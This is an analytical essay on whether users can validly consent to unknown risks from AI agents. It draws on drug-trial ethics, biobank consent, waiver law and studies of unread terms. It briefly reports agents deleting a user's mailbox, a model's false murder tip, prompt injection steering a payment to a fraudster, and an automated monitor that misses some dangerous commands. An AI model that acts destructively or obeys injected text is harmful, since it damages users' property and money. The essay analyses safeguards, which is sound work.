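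Marriage is also a less helpful comparison for defenders than it first appears. A woman who marries has protections she did not have to negotiate, since courts can divide the couple's property and end the marriage. Surgical patients likewise rely on licensing and their surgeon's duty of care. Critics can argue that people may reasonably consent to the unknown in these cases because others have limited the harm they could suffer, whereas someone who installs an experimental agent often has no such protection.

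## The case that consent to unknown risks is valid under safeguards

*AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (*Philosophy and Technology*, 2024) argues that consent to AI can be valid without being perfectly informed, provided institutions protect the user's autonomy. Some services can change how they work after a user has accepted the terms, so nobody can know at that moment what she is agreeing to. The article calls this problem "radical ignorance" and accepts that it makes informed consent to some kinds of AI impossible. But surgical patients and married couples also agree to things they cannot foresee, and most people think their consent is valid. The article attributes the validity of their consent to the same kind of institutional protection.

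Supporters of this view can agree with critics that users do not understand what an agent will do, and still think their consent can be valid with safeguards. Oddly, this means two users could press the same button with the same knowledge, yet only one would validly consent, because only her agent had the right protections. A critic may object that protections make a user safer without making her consent any better. For example, a backup would save her mailbox even if someone had installed the agent without her knowledge.

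Defenders can reply that some safeguards change what a user is agreeing to. If she agrees to "whatever the agent does, short of deleting mail, until I stop it", she accepts a risk with limits she can understand, whereas "whatever the agent does" is too vague for anyone to weigh. Other safeguards let her reconsider as she learns more, so less depends on her initial consent. On this view, a safeguard helps make her consent valid only if it limits the risk or lets her keep deciding, though other safeguards may still be worth having.

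Some philosophers also distinguish ignorance from error. Unlike someone with a false belief, a person who knows that she does not know how an agent fails can allow for this when she decides. Summer Yue seems to have been in error, since she took the agent's success in a small inbox as a sign that it was reliable. Bioethicists invoke a right not to know for patients who would rather not have some medical information. Chomanski and Lauwaert argue that people have a similar right online, and that online consent is therefore valid, with caveats. Their argument helps defend a user who skips a warning, but it helps less with failures nobody has imagined, because there is no information for her to decline.

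### What research rules add to the warning

Researchers who test a new drug on people cannot list all its risks, because the test is partly meant to find them. The Common Rule is a US federal regulation on research with human participants. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), researchers must, when appropriate, tell participants that a procedure may involve risks that are "currently unforeseeable".

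The statement tells a volunteer almost nothing about what might happen to her, but the rule adds other protections. Where appropriate, researchers must promise to tell her about significant new findings that might affect her willingness to continue. She may leave at any time without penalty or loss of benefits she is otherwise entitled to. The consent form cannot make her waive her legal rights or release the researchers or their sponsor from liability for negligence. OHRP and FDA, the federal offices responsible for research participants and for drugs, proposed in draft guidance to treat wording as exculpatory if it even appears to free someone from such liability.

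A volunteer in a drug trial accepts that the drug may turn out to be dangerous, but not that the researchers may be careless. OpenClaw's setup warning resembles the trial's statement about unforeseeable risks, but it does not come with the duties that researchers owe volunteers.

### Broad consent

Another form of research consent looks closer to switching on an agent. Biobanks store blood, tissue and health data for studies that nobody has designed yet. Donors can give broad consent, which is narrower than blanket consent to any future research. They agree to a described range of future uses under stated safeguards, without knowing each use. *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study* describes donors to such projects as reassured by governance that includes ethics review, and gives UK Biobank as a successful example.

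Scholars disagree about whether broad consent is informed consent. Supporters argue that a donor can understand what she is deciding about, which is a kind of research and the people who will oversee it. Faden and Beauchamp's account of authorisation leaves room for this, since it allows a person to give permission within general guidelines. Opponents argue that she might object strongly to one particular study and will never have the chance to say so. *Dynamic Consent: a potential solution to some of the challenges of modern biomedical research* reports doubts about whether broad consent informs people of a study's aims or respects their values. It also describes how Sweden's Data Inspection Board temporarily suspended the biobank Lifegene in 2013, after many people had joined. The board thought the broad consent did not describe the research well enough to satisfy forthcoming regulation.

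Not all donors favour broad consent. In a survey described in *Public awareness of and attitudes towards research biobanks in Latvia*, most respondents preferred to consent to each study, although Latvian biobanks use broad consent. However, *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research*, a review of studies of people who had gone through the consent procedure, found that the number of options offered influences their decisions. It also warns against translating participants' views directly into ethical guidance.

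Supporters of broad consent cannot simply extend it to agents. *General requirements for informed consent* (2019), in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows broad consent to replace ordinary informed consent only for storing, maintaining and reusing identifiable data and samples. A parallel Environmental Protection Agency rule forbids researchers to make that substitution when they intentionally expose people to a substance. A donor's blood has already left her body, so a later study of it can harm her mainly by revealing something about her. An agent acts on accounts its user is still using, which makes the user in some ways more like a person given a substance in a study than like a donor.

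### Asking again

Dynamic consent is meant to give donors more control. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* describes it as a digital platform on which participants can follow what a biobank does, change their preferences and withdraw. Researchers can use the platform to ask about each new study, but Kaye and colleagues, who developed the idea, would also let participants choose broad consent. Hugging Face's *Can AI Be Consentful?* proposes something similar for AI, with permissions that change as a system's capabilities change.

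Dynamic consent can become routine, as permission prompts do. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* warns of "consent fatigue" and argues that routine consent loses what makes it valid. Someone also has to decide how different a new use of a sample must be before the donor is told. These problems are worse with agents, because a biobank may start a few studies a year with a donor's sample, while an agent may take hundreds of steps in an afternoon. Dynamic consent may work better for less frequent changes. A company could ask users again when it replaces the model behind an agent or gives the agent a new power.

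### The London drug trial

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that no human had taken before. The German company TeGenero had developed it for rheumatoid arthritis and leukaemia, and hired Parexel to run the trial at Northwick Park Hospital. *Ethical Considerations in Phase I studies*, a teaching case, gives the dose as 1/500 of the highest used in animals and the payment as £2,000. By midnight all six needed intensive care for a cytokine storm, a runaway immune reaction. All survived, though doctors expected some to have lasting disabilities.

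The volunteers had signed a form after receiving an information sheet that was accurate but incomplete. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) quotes the sheet's warning that the study "may involve risks that are currently unforeseen". The sheet also said that animal studies had shown no significant side effects, and that animals were not a precise guide to what would happen in humans.

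But TeGenero had foreseen the possibility of a cytokine storm in its brochure for investigators, which called for "appropriate counter-measures" without specifying them. The first information sheet, from December 2005, mentioned cytokine release. The ethics committee found the sheet too technical and asked for a simpler one, and the version of 9 February 2006 omitted the term. According to *What Did Parexel Tell the Participants in the TGN 1412 Trial?* (2006), a blog post summarising a Bloomberg investigation, the form compared a burst of cytokines to hives. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan said the company "hid the most serious threats with bland language".

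The volunteers were not told their chance of receiving the antibody either. Two of the eight men in the first group received a placebo, so each had a 75% chance of getting the antibody. One participant, Raste Khan, said he had assumed it was "50/50". He also claimed that staff had urged him to sign first and promised to explain afterwards.

A clearer sheet would have solved only part of the problem. In *Performance-based readability testing of participant materials for a phase I trial*, Knapp, Raynor and colleagues gave the original 5,588-word sheet to ten men of the same age group as the volunteers and asked them to find and explain 21 points. On six points, including the existence of a placebo group, no more than eight men succeeded. The researchers then rewrote the sheet at almost the same length, with headings, a summary and plainer wording. All 20 men who tested the new version found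 and understood 17 of the points, and the average answering time fell from 40 minutes to 25. But the rewrite kept the original meaning, so a reader who understood every word would still not have learned what the first sheet had left out.

The warning about unforeseen risks did cover the possibility that the animal results might not hold for the volunteers. It could support their consent to a reaction that nobody had thought of, but not to one that TeGenero had named in its own documents, because the volunteers were unaware of that risk only because nobody had told them. Likewise, if a company that sells agents has already seen a failure, "this software may behave unexpectedly" is not an adequate warning about it.

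### Why the first failure matters most

The men received their infusions ten minutes apart, starting at 08:00, and the last of the six who got the antibody had his at 09:00. Symptoms began within one to two hours, so the first man could have fallen ill by about the time the sixth was receiving his dose, too late to protect the others. Had the doctors waited two hours after the first infusion, they would probably have seen his reaction and spared the other five men.

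An early reaction is most informative when a risk is poorly understood. An example from the Royal Statistical Society shows this, although the Society uses it to argue for more background research before anyone tests such a drug on people. It imagines two researchers. Jones is certain that a drug has a 0.9% chance of causing a side effect in each person. Smith is 99% sure that the chance is only 0.1%, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the drug is very dangerous and harms 80% of those who take it. Smith's overall estimate for the first volunteer is almost the same as Jones's:

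0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.8 ≈ 0.009

Then the first volunteer falls ill. Jones still puts the next volunteer's risk at 0.9%, since he was certain of the rate. For Smith, the probability that the drug is the dangerous kind rises from 1% to 0.008/0.009, or about 89%, and the chance that the next volunteer will be harmed rises to about 71%. A gap between doses would give Smith time to act on this.

A user who switches on a new agent is usually in Smith's position. Many people run the same agent, so if one of them loses a mailbox because of a flaw in the software, the others may be at risk too. The loss can help protect them only if somebody hears about it and is able to act. When nobody can list the risks beforehand, the safeguards must therefore ensure that few people are harmed at first and that everyone else finds out quickly.

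### Which safeguards an agent user has

Research volunteers have independent review. A regulator and an ethics committee approved the TGN1412 trial, although neither questioned the short gaps between doses. The committee asked for immunologists' opinions, and the only one that directly addressed the design was on TeGenero's notepaper. American users of AI agents generally have no comparable body to decide whether an agent is safe enough to install. Companies can invite outsiders to test their models, but the user has no assurance that anyone has examined her combination of agent, settings and accounts.

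Somebody also has to decide whether the total harm across all users is acceptable. Review can do this, but individual consent can't, because each user considers only her own risk. The Royal Statistical Society imagines a drug with a 1 in 5,000 chance of a serious side effect and a limit of 1 in 10,000. Researchers could meet the limit by recruiting a second volunteer and drawing lots for who gets the drug and who gets a placebo. Each would then face half the risk, but the expected number of injuries would be the same. Similarly, a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a mailbox might be worth taking for each of ten million users, yet about a hundred of them would lose theirs.

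Monitoring is easier with software than with a drug, at least in principle. The doctors in London took blood samples, but the cytokine results may not have been available that day. An agent can record every step as it happens, but the record protects a user only if somebody looks at it. Even Anthropic was slow to notice its model's false murder tip, and most users have neither its staff nor its tools. Some products use a second model to approve or block actions in the user's place. This can catch a mistake before it does harm, but the review is not independent if one company supplies both models.

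Stopping rules are a weaker point. Researchers decide before a drug trial which results will end it, so nobody has to make up a rule during an emergency. The closest equivalent for a single user is a standing rule that blocks deletion, which works if the software enforces it outside the conversation. To protect many users, somebody would have to suspend the agent for all of them after a serious failure. When the British regulator looked for other high-risk trials after TGN1412, it found six first-in-human studies that had not yet started, and all six sponsors agreed to suspend them. A company that runs an agent on its own servers could suspend it in the same way, but nobody can switch off every copy of an open-source program such as OpenClaw that people run at home.

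Few agent users can count on compensation, because companies can often ask them to waive claims, although consumer law voids some of these waivers. The Common Rule forbids researchers from asking volunteers to waive claims for negligence, but it does not guarantee that an injured volunteer will be paid. A promise to pay does not always help either, because the company may go bankrupt, as TeGenero did after the trial. The Royal Statistical Society therefore recommended insurance for every healthy volunteer. It wanted insurers to receive a formal risk assessment and thought they would probably also make their own. Insurance for agent users might likewise give someone other than the seller a financial reason to find out how often the agent fails.

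Of these safeguards, agent users most clearly have the right to withdraw, since they can usually uninstall the program or disconnect an account. They may be freer to withdraw than the London volunteers were. The first page of the men's form said that they could leave at any time without giving a reason, but page nine said that those who did so need not be paid. Greg Koski, a former head of the US office for protecting research participants, called this "a bait and switch".

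Withdrawal is less useful once something has gone wrong. The volunteers could not remove the antibody from their blood, and Yue could not stop her agent from her phone. But software, unlike drugs, can let people undo or rehearse an action. A mail program can keep deleted messages for a month, and an agent can do a dry run, which shows what its actions would change without changing anything. Yue could in principle have tested her agent on a full copy of her inbox, which might have revealed the failure that testing it on a small inbox did not.

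### Whether an agent is too unlike research

One objection to the comparison is that medical research serves the public, so society may have good reason to let donors consent broadly if this helps cure diseases. A company selling subscriptions to an agent cannot give the same reason for telling its customers less.

The objection is strong against using broad consent for agents without the oversight that comes with it, but weaker against the idea that safeguards can make consent to unknown risks valid. The chance that the drug would help future patients did not make the six London men's consent any more valid. Research is often commercial too. The Royal Statistical Society cites evidence that contract companies such as Parexel ran up to 90% of early-stage trials in Britain. A healthy volunteer gets no medical benefit from a trial, so the risk to her must be very small. Because an agent saves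 its user time, the user may reasonably accept more risk for her own benefit than researchers may ask a volunteer to accept for the benefit of others.

The difference in purpose matters more for what each side owes the other. The Royal Statistical Society compares a volunteer's agreement to an insurance contract, which requires "utmost good faith", meaning that neither side may withhold relevant information. Sellers of ordinary products usually owe their customers less. But if users of an experimental agent such as OpenClaw are helping its developers discover how it fails, they are doing part of a research volunteer's job without the same protections.

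Companies can answer that research safeguards are slow and expensive. The Royal Statistical Society partly concedes this. It says that starting with minute doses and raising them in minute steps would remove almost all risk but add years to a drug's development, and it doubts that the public would want that. Safeguards for agents could reasonably grow with the power an agent has. A drug trial's level of review would be excessive for an agent that books restaurants, but an agent with access to someone's savings would warrant more scrutiny.

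Critics can also fairly ask what consent contributes if safeguards provide most of the protection. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* argues that many medical decisions are justified by how institutions balance values such as patients' welfare and justice, and not by patients' autonomy. Defenders of the view can accept this and still give consent a role, because safeguards can make a risk acceptable to offer, but only the user can decide whether to take it with her own mailbox.

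## The case for protections that users cannot waive

A company can offer its users safeguards such as backups or insurance, or it can ask them to do without. The fourth view is that some safeguards should stay in place even if a user agrees to give them up. A contract could add to these protections but not reduce them. Many countries treat the minimum wage this way, so a worker who agrees to less can still claim the difference.

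Some protections that users cannot waive restrict the user, as when a product blocks its agent from sending her passwords to a stranger. Others restrict the company, as when a court refuses to enforce a clause in which the user gave up her right to compensation. Protections that bind only the company are much easier to defend because they leave the user free to run the agent however she likes.

### Four reasons for a floor

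If users do not understand what they agree to, a waiver is poor evidence of what they want, so courts lose little by ignoring it. This argument weakens as users learn more, and it hardly applies to an expert who has studied how her agent fails.

A user may also fully understand a waiver but have no way to refuse it except by going without the agent, and better warnings would not change that. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) summarises a symposium that this trade group for retail banks held with technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates. Participants doubted that consumers could obtain any significant protection by contract, because consumers have little bargaining power and rarely read the terms.

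A third reason is that the company can often prevent the harm more cheaply than users can. Suppose a million people use an agent, and each year one in a thousand loses files worth $500, for a total loss of $500,000. The company could fix the fault for $200,000 a year, while users could protect themselves only by paying $5 each for a backup, or $5 million altogether. The company ought to fix it, but has less reason to if its terms leave the losses with users. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider".

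Users sometimes have some control over the risk, since they decide which accounts to connect to an agent. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that liability rules must account for how much control the injured person had. He contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car with a patient whose hospital uses AI without his knowledge.

The last reason concerns when others may interfere with a choice that is bad for the person making it. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguishes hard paternalism from soft paternalism. Hard paternalism overrides even a fully voluntary choice for the person's own good. Soft paternalism interferes only when the choice is not voluntary enough, or temporarily, to find out whether it is. Feinberg discusses John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. A bystander may seize the man if there is no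 time to warn him, because he presumably does not want to fall into the river. If he knows about the danger and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist lets him.

Seana Shiffrin's *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000) argues that a court can refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract simply because it does not want to help the stronger party exploit the weaker one. The court need not claim to know the weaker party's interests better than he does, and the argument applies whether or not he agreed voluntarily. Similarly, someone might refuse to drive a friend to a loan shark because she wants no part in the loan, without claiming any right to stop him from walking there. The argument supports refusing to enforce a user's waiver, but it gives a company no reason to block what she does with her own files.

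### The hospital release

Courts have long refused to enforce some waivers. In 1956 the medical centre of the University of California, Los Angeles, admitted Hugo Tunkl after he signed a form releasing it from liability for its employees' negligence. He later sued over his treatment by two of its doctors. The California Supreme Court held the release invalid in *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (1963).

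Tunkl was in great pain and under sedation when he signed the hospital's release, and he probably could not read it. But a jury found that he knew, or should have known, what it meant, so the court had to decide whether even a release he understood was enforceable. It listed six characteristics of contracts in which such releases are invalid, and said a contract needs only some of them. The hospital's contract had all six. The last column of the table below applies them to a subscription agent that a company runs on its own servers.

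| Characteristic | The hospital | A subscription agent |
|---|---|---|
| The business suits public regulation | State law already regulated hospitals | Plausible |
| The service is important, often a practical necessity | Patients needed its staff's particular skills | Doubtful for most people |
| The business serves any member of the public who qualifies | It took patients whose illnesses suited its research | Anyone can subscribe |
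| The business has a decisive bargaining advantage | Patients could not negotiate or easily go elsewhere | Users cannot negotiate, but can choose a rival |
| The contract is a standard form, with no option to pay more for protection against negligence | Patients had to accept the release | Common, though a company could sell the option |
| The customer's person or property is under the business's control | Patients were in the hospital's hands | The agent controls the connected accounts while it works |

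Necessity would probably be the hardest point for a user to establish, though it would become easier if people came to need agents to deal with banks or government offices.

In *Tunkl*, the university also argued that research hospitals should be exempt because nobody had yet settled the proper standard of care for new treatments. The court replied that patients would still have to prove negligence, and that the standard would take the experimental nature of the treatment into account. A company selling an experimental agent could expect a similar answer. But the need to prove negligence also limits how much *Tunkl* protects users. Someone who loses her mailbox through a failure that reasonable care would not have prevented has no negligence claim, even if she never signed a waiver. The court also did not object to people accepting risks in private, voluntary deals.

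### Floors in sales and product law

Section 2-719 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model for American states' laws on sales of goods, lets sellers limit or exclude compensation for the further losses that a faulty product causes, unless the limit is unconscionable. The section presumes that a limit is unconscionable when it covers injuries from consumer goods, but not when it covers commercial losses. Agents mostly put money and data at risk, so the presumption would seldom help their users, and it is debatable whether software counts as "goods".

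The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. Its definition of a product includes software, and its recitals, which explain its purpose, extend this to AI systems that people use through the cloud. Article 15 requires member states to ensure that no contract term can limit or exclude a company's liability to an injured person.

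The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market on or after 9 December 2026. Agents already on the market before then remain under the old directive, although an update that substantially changes one may bring it under the new rules.

The directive addresses some of the questions about consent to opaque agents. According to its recitals, a manufacturer cannot escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects", and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. The manufacturer's liability is not reduced if an attacker exploits a security flaw that made the product defective, which should help victims of prompt injection. If the system's complexity makes it hard for a user to prove a defect, the user may need to show only that a defect is likely.

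Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. They may therefore escape liability for the failures that users are least able to consent to, though member states may remove the defence for some products. Courts can also reduce compensation if the user was partly at fault.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy, so of the three main risks to an agent's user, it covers lost files but not drained accounts or exposed correspondence. It also does not cover the loss of a mailbox that the owner used partly for work, and an owner who can restore her mail at no cost has not necessarily suffered a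 financial loss. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may include OpenClaw.

### A $900 payment to the wrong person

Suppose an American user gives an agent access to her bank account and asks it to pay a plumber. The agent confuses two people with similar names and sends $900 to the wrong one, who refuses to return it. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, limits what consumers can lose through unauthorised payments from their bank accounts. It helps her only if this payment counts as "unauthorised".

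Under the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom she gave her card, code or other means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. An official comment adds that she is "fully liable" if a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority she gave.

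The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so the agent is not one. If a court treats the company running the agent as the person who made the payment, the exclusion applies because the user gave that company access. If the court treats the agent as her tool, she made the payment herself. Either way the payment is not unauthorised, and she cannot recover any of the $900 from the bank.

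The figures below assume that she reports the payment within 60 days of the statement showing it. They follow the limits in *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* in the eCFR, an online copy of the federal rules.

| What happens | Unauthorised? | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays the wrong person by mistake | Probably not | $900 |
| She has told the bank that the agent may no longer pay, but it does | Yes | Nothing |
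| A thief steals her card and takes $900, and she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft | Yes | At most $50 |
| She waits a week to report the theft, and the thief takes the $900 on the fourth business day | Yes | Up to $500 |
| Text hidden in an email tricks the agent into paying a fraudster | Unsettled | Anything from nothing to $900 |

A payment that an agent makes because of hidden text is a hard case. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a payment as unauthorised when a criminal obtains access to the account by hacking or fraud, but here the fraudster manipulated an agent with legitimate access and never had the user's details.

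Lawyers and bankers disagree about how settled the law is. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, considers the dispute between user and bank largely settled in the bank's favour. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it an open question whether the exclusion applies to agents. Another law firm, Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), warns that banks may have to bear the losses from agents' mistakes, partly because Regulation E separately requires them to correct "incorrect" transfers. Goodwin's reading seems stronger for a simple mistake, since the bank sent the money where the agent told it to.

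The statute forbids any agreement that waives the consumer's rights under it, and the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* confirms that a bank cannot use a contract to increase her share of an unauthorised loss. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the bank has told customers they are responsible for what their agents do with their money. Such a notice cannot make them pay for a thief's transfers beyond the legal limits. But the user in this example lost the protection without signing a waiver, when she connected the agent. A protection that ends when the user gives access still depends on her consent, and it treats that consent rather crudely, because the rule ignores what she asked the agent to do.

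She might still claim against the company that supplied the agent. Goodwin describes this question as unresolved and says the answer depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Participants in the bankers' symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims, given legal fees and the arbitration clauses in most online terms. Even if she cannot waive her right to claim, using it may be too expensive when only $900 is at stake.

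### Whether hard denies are a floor

Companies can also build minimum protections into their products. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has an auto mode, now the default for many users, in which an automated review approves or blocks each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies", actions that the reviewing model should never approve, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. Organisations can add actions that they want blocked even when their own staff request them.

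Hard denies are not non-waivable protections in the legal sense, because the user can switch to another mode or run the command herself. They do prevent her from waiving the protection by accident, because neither an approval typed in the middle of a task nor an instruction hidden in a web page can override them. This resembles Feinberg's soft paternalism, since the product stops her at first but lets her proceed if she insists.

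If she runs the command herself, she takes one risk and the agent gains no new powers. If she switches to a mode without checks to allow one upload, she also loses protection against every other dangerous action until she switches back. Her decision would show that she accepts a particular risk only if the product let her allow that one action and nothing else.

Hard denies also work only if the reviewing model detects the forbidden action. In one of Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, so a rule with no exceptions may still fail. Anthropic could change the rule in an update, and the failure of a hard deny does not by itself entitle a user to compensation.

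### The objection from autonomy

Critics of protections that users cannot waive say that competent adults should be free to take risks with their own property. A programmer might want an unrestricted agent for an experiment on a spare computer, and a company that refuses to provide one overrides her judgement. Soft paternalism offers no reason to stop her if she understands the danger. Defenders of these protections should concede this case, and a product can allow for it by letting her deliberately leave the protected mode.

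The objection is weaker against a rule that makes the company pay for the harm its defective product causes. She can still run the experiment, and Shiffrin's argument explains why a court might decline to enforce her waiver without doubting her competence. But the rule has the drawback that Schwartz and Wilde saw in banning harsh terms, since nobody can buy the agent for less by giving up compensation. In the earlier example, a company that had to pay for lost files would spend about 20 cents per user to fix the fault, or 50 cents on compensation if it didn't. A careful user who keeps her own backups would help pay for this but gain little from it. Few people would miss 50 cents, but the charge could be substantial for an agent that manages people's savings.

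*Tunkl* suggests a compromise, because one factor against the hospital was that patients could not pay a reasonable extra fee for protection against negligence. A company that sold its agent both with and without that protection would have a better case for enforcing the cheaper contract. The European directive does not allow this choice for the losses it covers. Its approach makes more sense if most buyers would take the cheaper version without understanding what they had given up than if they would choose knowingly.

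### The objection from cost

Protections can also make agents less useful. Goodwin notes that asking users to review a merchant's terms before every purchase would reduce disputes but make the product less attractive. Users may then turn to something less safe. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. It also reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks altogether. Auto mode users at business customers also submit about 25% more code changes, although the people who chose the mode may already have been more productive.

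These figures are evidence against protections that interrupt people. A duty to compensate does not interrupt anyone, and an automated review interrupts people much less than constant prompts do. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May 2026 had included a blocked action.

Businesses can also react to costs. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that major banks are moving to keep agents out of customers' accounts, and they would have more reason to do so if they had to refund every mistaken payment. The Consumer Bankers Association expects some agents to send money through new payment systems, including cryptocurrency, that may be cheaper but offer less protection. Europe's exemption for non-commercial open-source software could also lead users to agents with less protection, if liability costs make commercial agents more expensive than free ones.

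But the association also credits the 1978 Act with giving Americans the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments. Card networks later went beyond the legal minimum and promised that customers would not pay for unauthorised transactions, because this encouraged people to use cards. This history suggests that a legal minimum of protection can increase demand for an unfamiliar product. However, card networks could recover the cost through fees on merchants, while the developers of a free agent have no such income.

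Lawmakers can limit the move to unguarded tools by placing some protections outside the agent. A mail service's recovery period for deleted messages protects its customers whichever agent they use. Similarly, a bank could hold an agent's first payment to a new recipient for a day. The delay would inconvenience people who needed to pay a plumber immediately, but it would have given the user in the $900 example time to notice the wrong name.

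## Whether people read and understand what they agree to

A bank that delays an agent's payment protects its customer whether or not she has read anything. But people who put more weight on her consent have to care how much she understood when she gave it. The common complaint that nobody reads the terms covers four different failures. A person may never open the document, open it but not read it, or read it but not understand it. She may also understand it but be unable to act on what she has learned, for example because every rival product has the same clause. A more prominent link could lead more people to open the terms, and plainer wording could help them understand, but neither would give them a better offer to choose.

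### Opening the document

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement.

An earlier version of the paper (2009), which covered 66 companies, describes the method. A research firm recruited a panel of American households that let it record every web page they visited and how long they stayed. In January 2007 the panel made 120,545 visits of at least two pages to software sellers' sites, and opened a licence during 55 of them. Many of these visitors were probably just browsing, but of the 3,534 who began to check out, only six had opened a licence.

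The researchers counted a licence as opened if it was on the screen for more than a second, so even these figures overstate how many people read the terms. They left out companies that made customers click "I agree" while paying, so their results show only how rarely people look for terms when they aren't asked to agree to them. *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2011) compared sellers that required explicit agreement with sellers that didn't, using the records of 47,399 households and 81 software sellers. Shoppers were only about 0.36 percent more likely to view a licence if they had to agree to it explicitly.

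These figures weaken Schwartz and Wilde's argument that careful readers protect everyone else. Bakos and colleagues estimated that one favourable term, a year of maintenance and support, cost sellers about 20% of a program's price. Including the term would therefore be profitable only if roughly 20% of shoppers read the licence and left when the term was missing. The share who actually read it was about 200 times smaller. In the earlier example of a company that makes $10 a month from each subscriber, so few readers could deter only a clause that saved the company less than 2 cents a month per subscriber. Companies may still offer decent terms to protect their reputations, but the researchers did not test this.

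### Reading it

In Bakos and colleagues' records, the median visit to a licence lasted 29 seconds, although the average licence had 2,277 words and would have taken eight to ten minutes to read.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, tested whether people read the terms they accept by asking 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Students could skip the privacy policy, and 74% did. All of them were then shown the terms of service, which would have taken about 16 minutes to read. The median student spent 14 seconds on them, enough to read about 60 words, and 93% accepted the terms, which included a clause requiring them to give up their first-born child as payment.

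The researchers report that 98% of the students missed this clause and another about sharing data with employers and the US National Security Agency. They inferred this from the concerns the students mentioned afterwards, so a few may have noticed the clause about children and taken it for a joke, though the reading times make that unlikely for most of them.

The same researchers reported similar results for 500 Americans aged 50 and over in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022). NameDrop's terms required users to give up a kidney, yet 417 participants accepted them and only four mentioned the kidney. The 83 who refused had not spent significantly longer reading than those who accepted, so a refusal is not good evidence of reading either. People's own accounts of their reading are not good evidence either. In a companion survey, the participants claimed to spend 12 or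 13 minutes on the terms of real social networks when they joined, but their median time on NameDrop's was 32 seconds.

NameDrop's users had little at stake. They believed they were reviewing a site before its launch and could have their accounts deleted afterwards. Someone about to connect an agent to their bank account has more reason to be careful.

She would still have a lot to read if she treated every website that way. McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, did not study whether people read, but calculated how long it would take them. The median privacy policy among 75 popular sites had 2,514 words, or about ten minutes' reading at 250 words a minute. Using data from the audience-measurement company Nielsen, they estimated that the average American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year:

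1,462 policies × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year

Reading privacy policies for 244 hours a year works out to about 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent an estimated 72 minutes a day online. Skimming them would take 154 hours a year, based on how long participants in an online test needed to find one fact in a policy. *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies* (Tkacik, 2017) quotes Cranor, who studies these documents for a living: "I do not spend 244 hours per year reading privacy policies". Terms of use can be even longer. A collection from 75 social platforms averages about 6,700 words, or 27 minutes of reading, per document (Oxford Law Blogs, 2023).

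### Understanding it

App permissions are much shorter than contracts, which makes them a better test of understanding. In 2011, an Android phone listed the permissions an app requested before installing it, and the user could accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 install apps on their own phones in a laboratory. About 17% of each group looked at the permissions. In the laboratory group, 42% did not know the list existed.

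The survey included three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions let an app do. Of the 302 people who answered all three, only eight got them all right, which required choosing every correct option and no wrong ones. About half of the answers included at least one correct option, so many people had a rough idea of what a permission meant but were wrong about how much it allowed.

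The researchers also asked the laboratory group whether an app they had recently used could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. One man who got it wrong had some experience developing Android apps. The app he was asked about had no permission to send texts, but he did not know whether Android had a separate permission for that, and assumed that other permissions on the list covered it. Android had 134 permissions at the time. Felt and colleagues conclude that people cannot understand an app's permissions without knowing which ones it lacks.

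### Acting on it

More than half of the people in Felt and colleagues' survey said they had once decided against an app because of its permissions. When the researchers asked 25 people for details in a laboratory study, five could describe a case. Two of those five understood permissions very poorly, so people sometimes act on a warning they have misread. Only two of the 25 paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and had cancelled an installation because of them.

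In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (2012), Marotta-Wurgler found that shoppers who read a software licence were equally likely to buy the product however one-sided the terms were. They may not have understood the licence, may not have cared, or may have found nothing better elsewhere. Only in the last case were they unable to act on what they read, and purchase records cannot distinguish that case from the other two. None of these studies directly measures whether people were unable to act. The Android users faced a version of this problem, because they could not refuse individual permissions and still keep the app.

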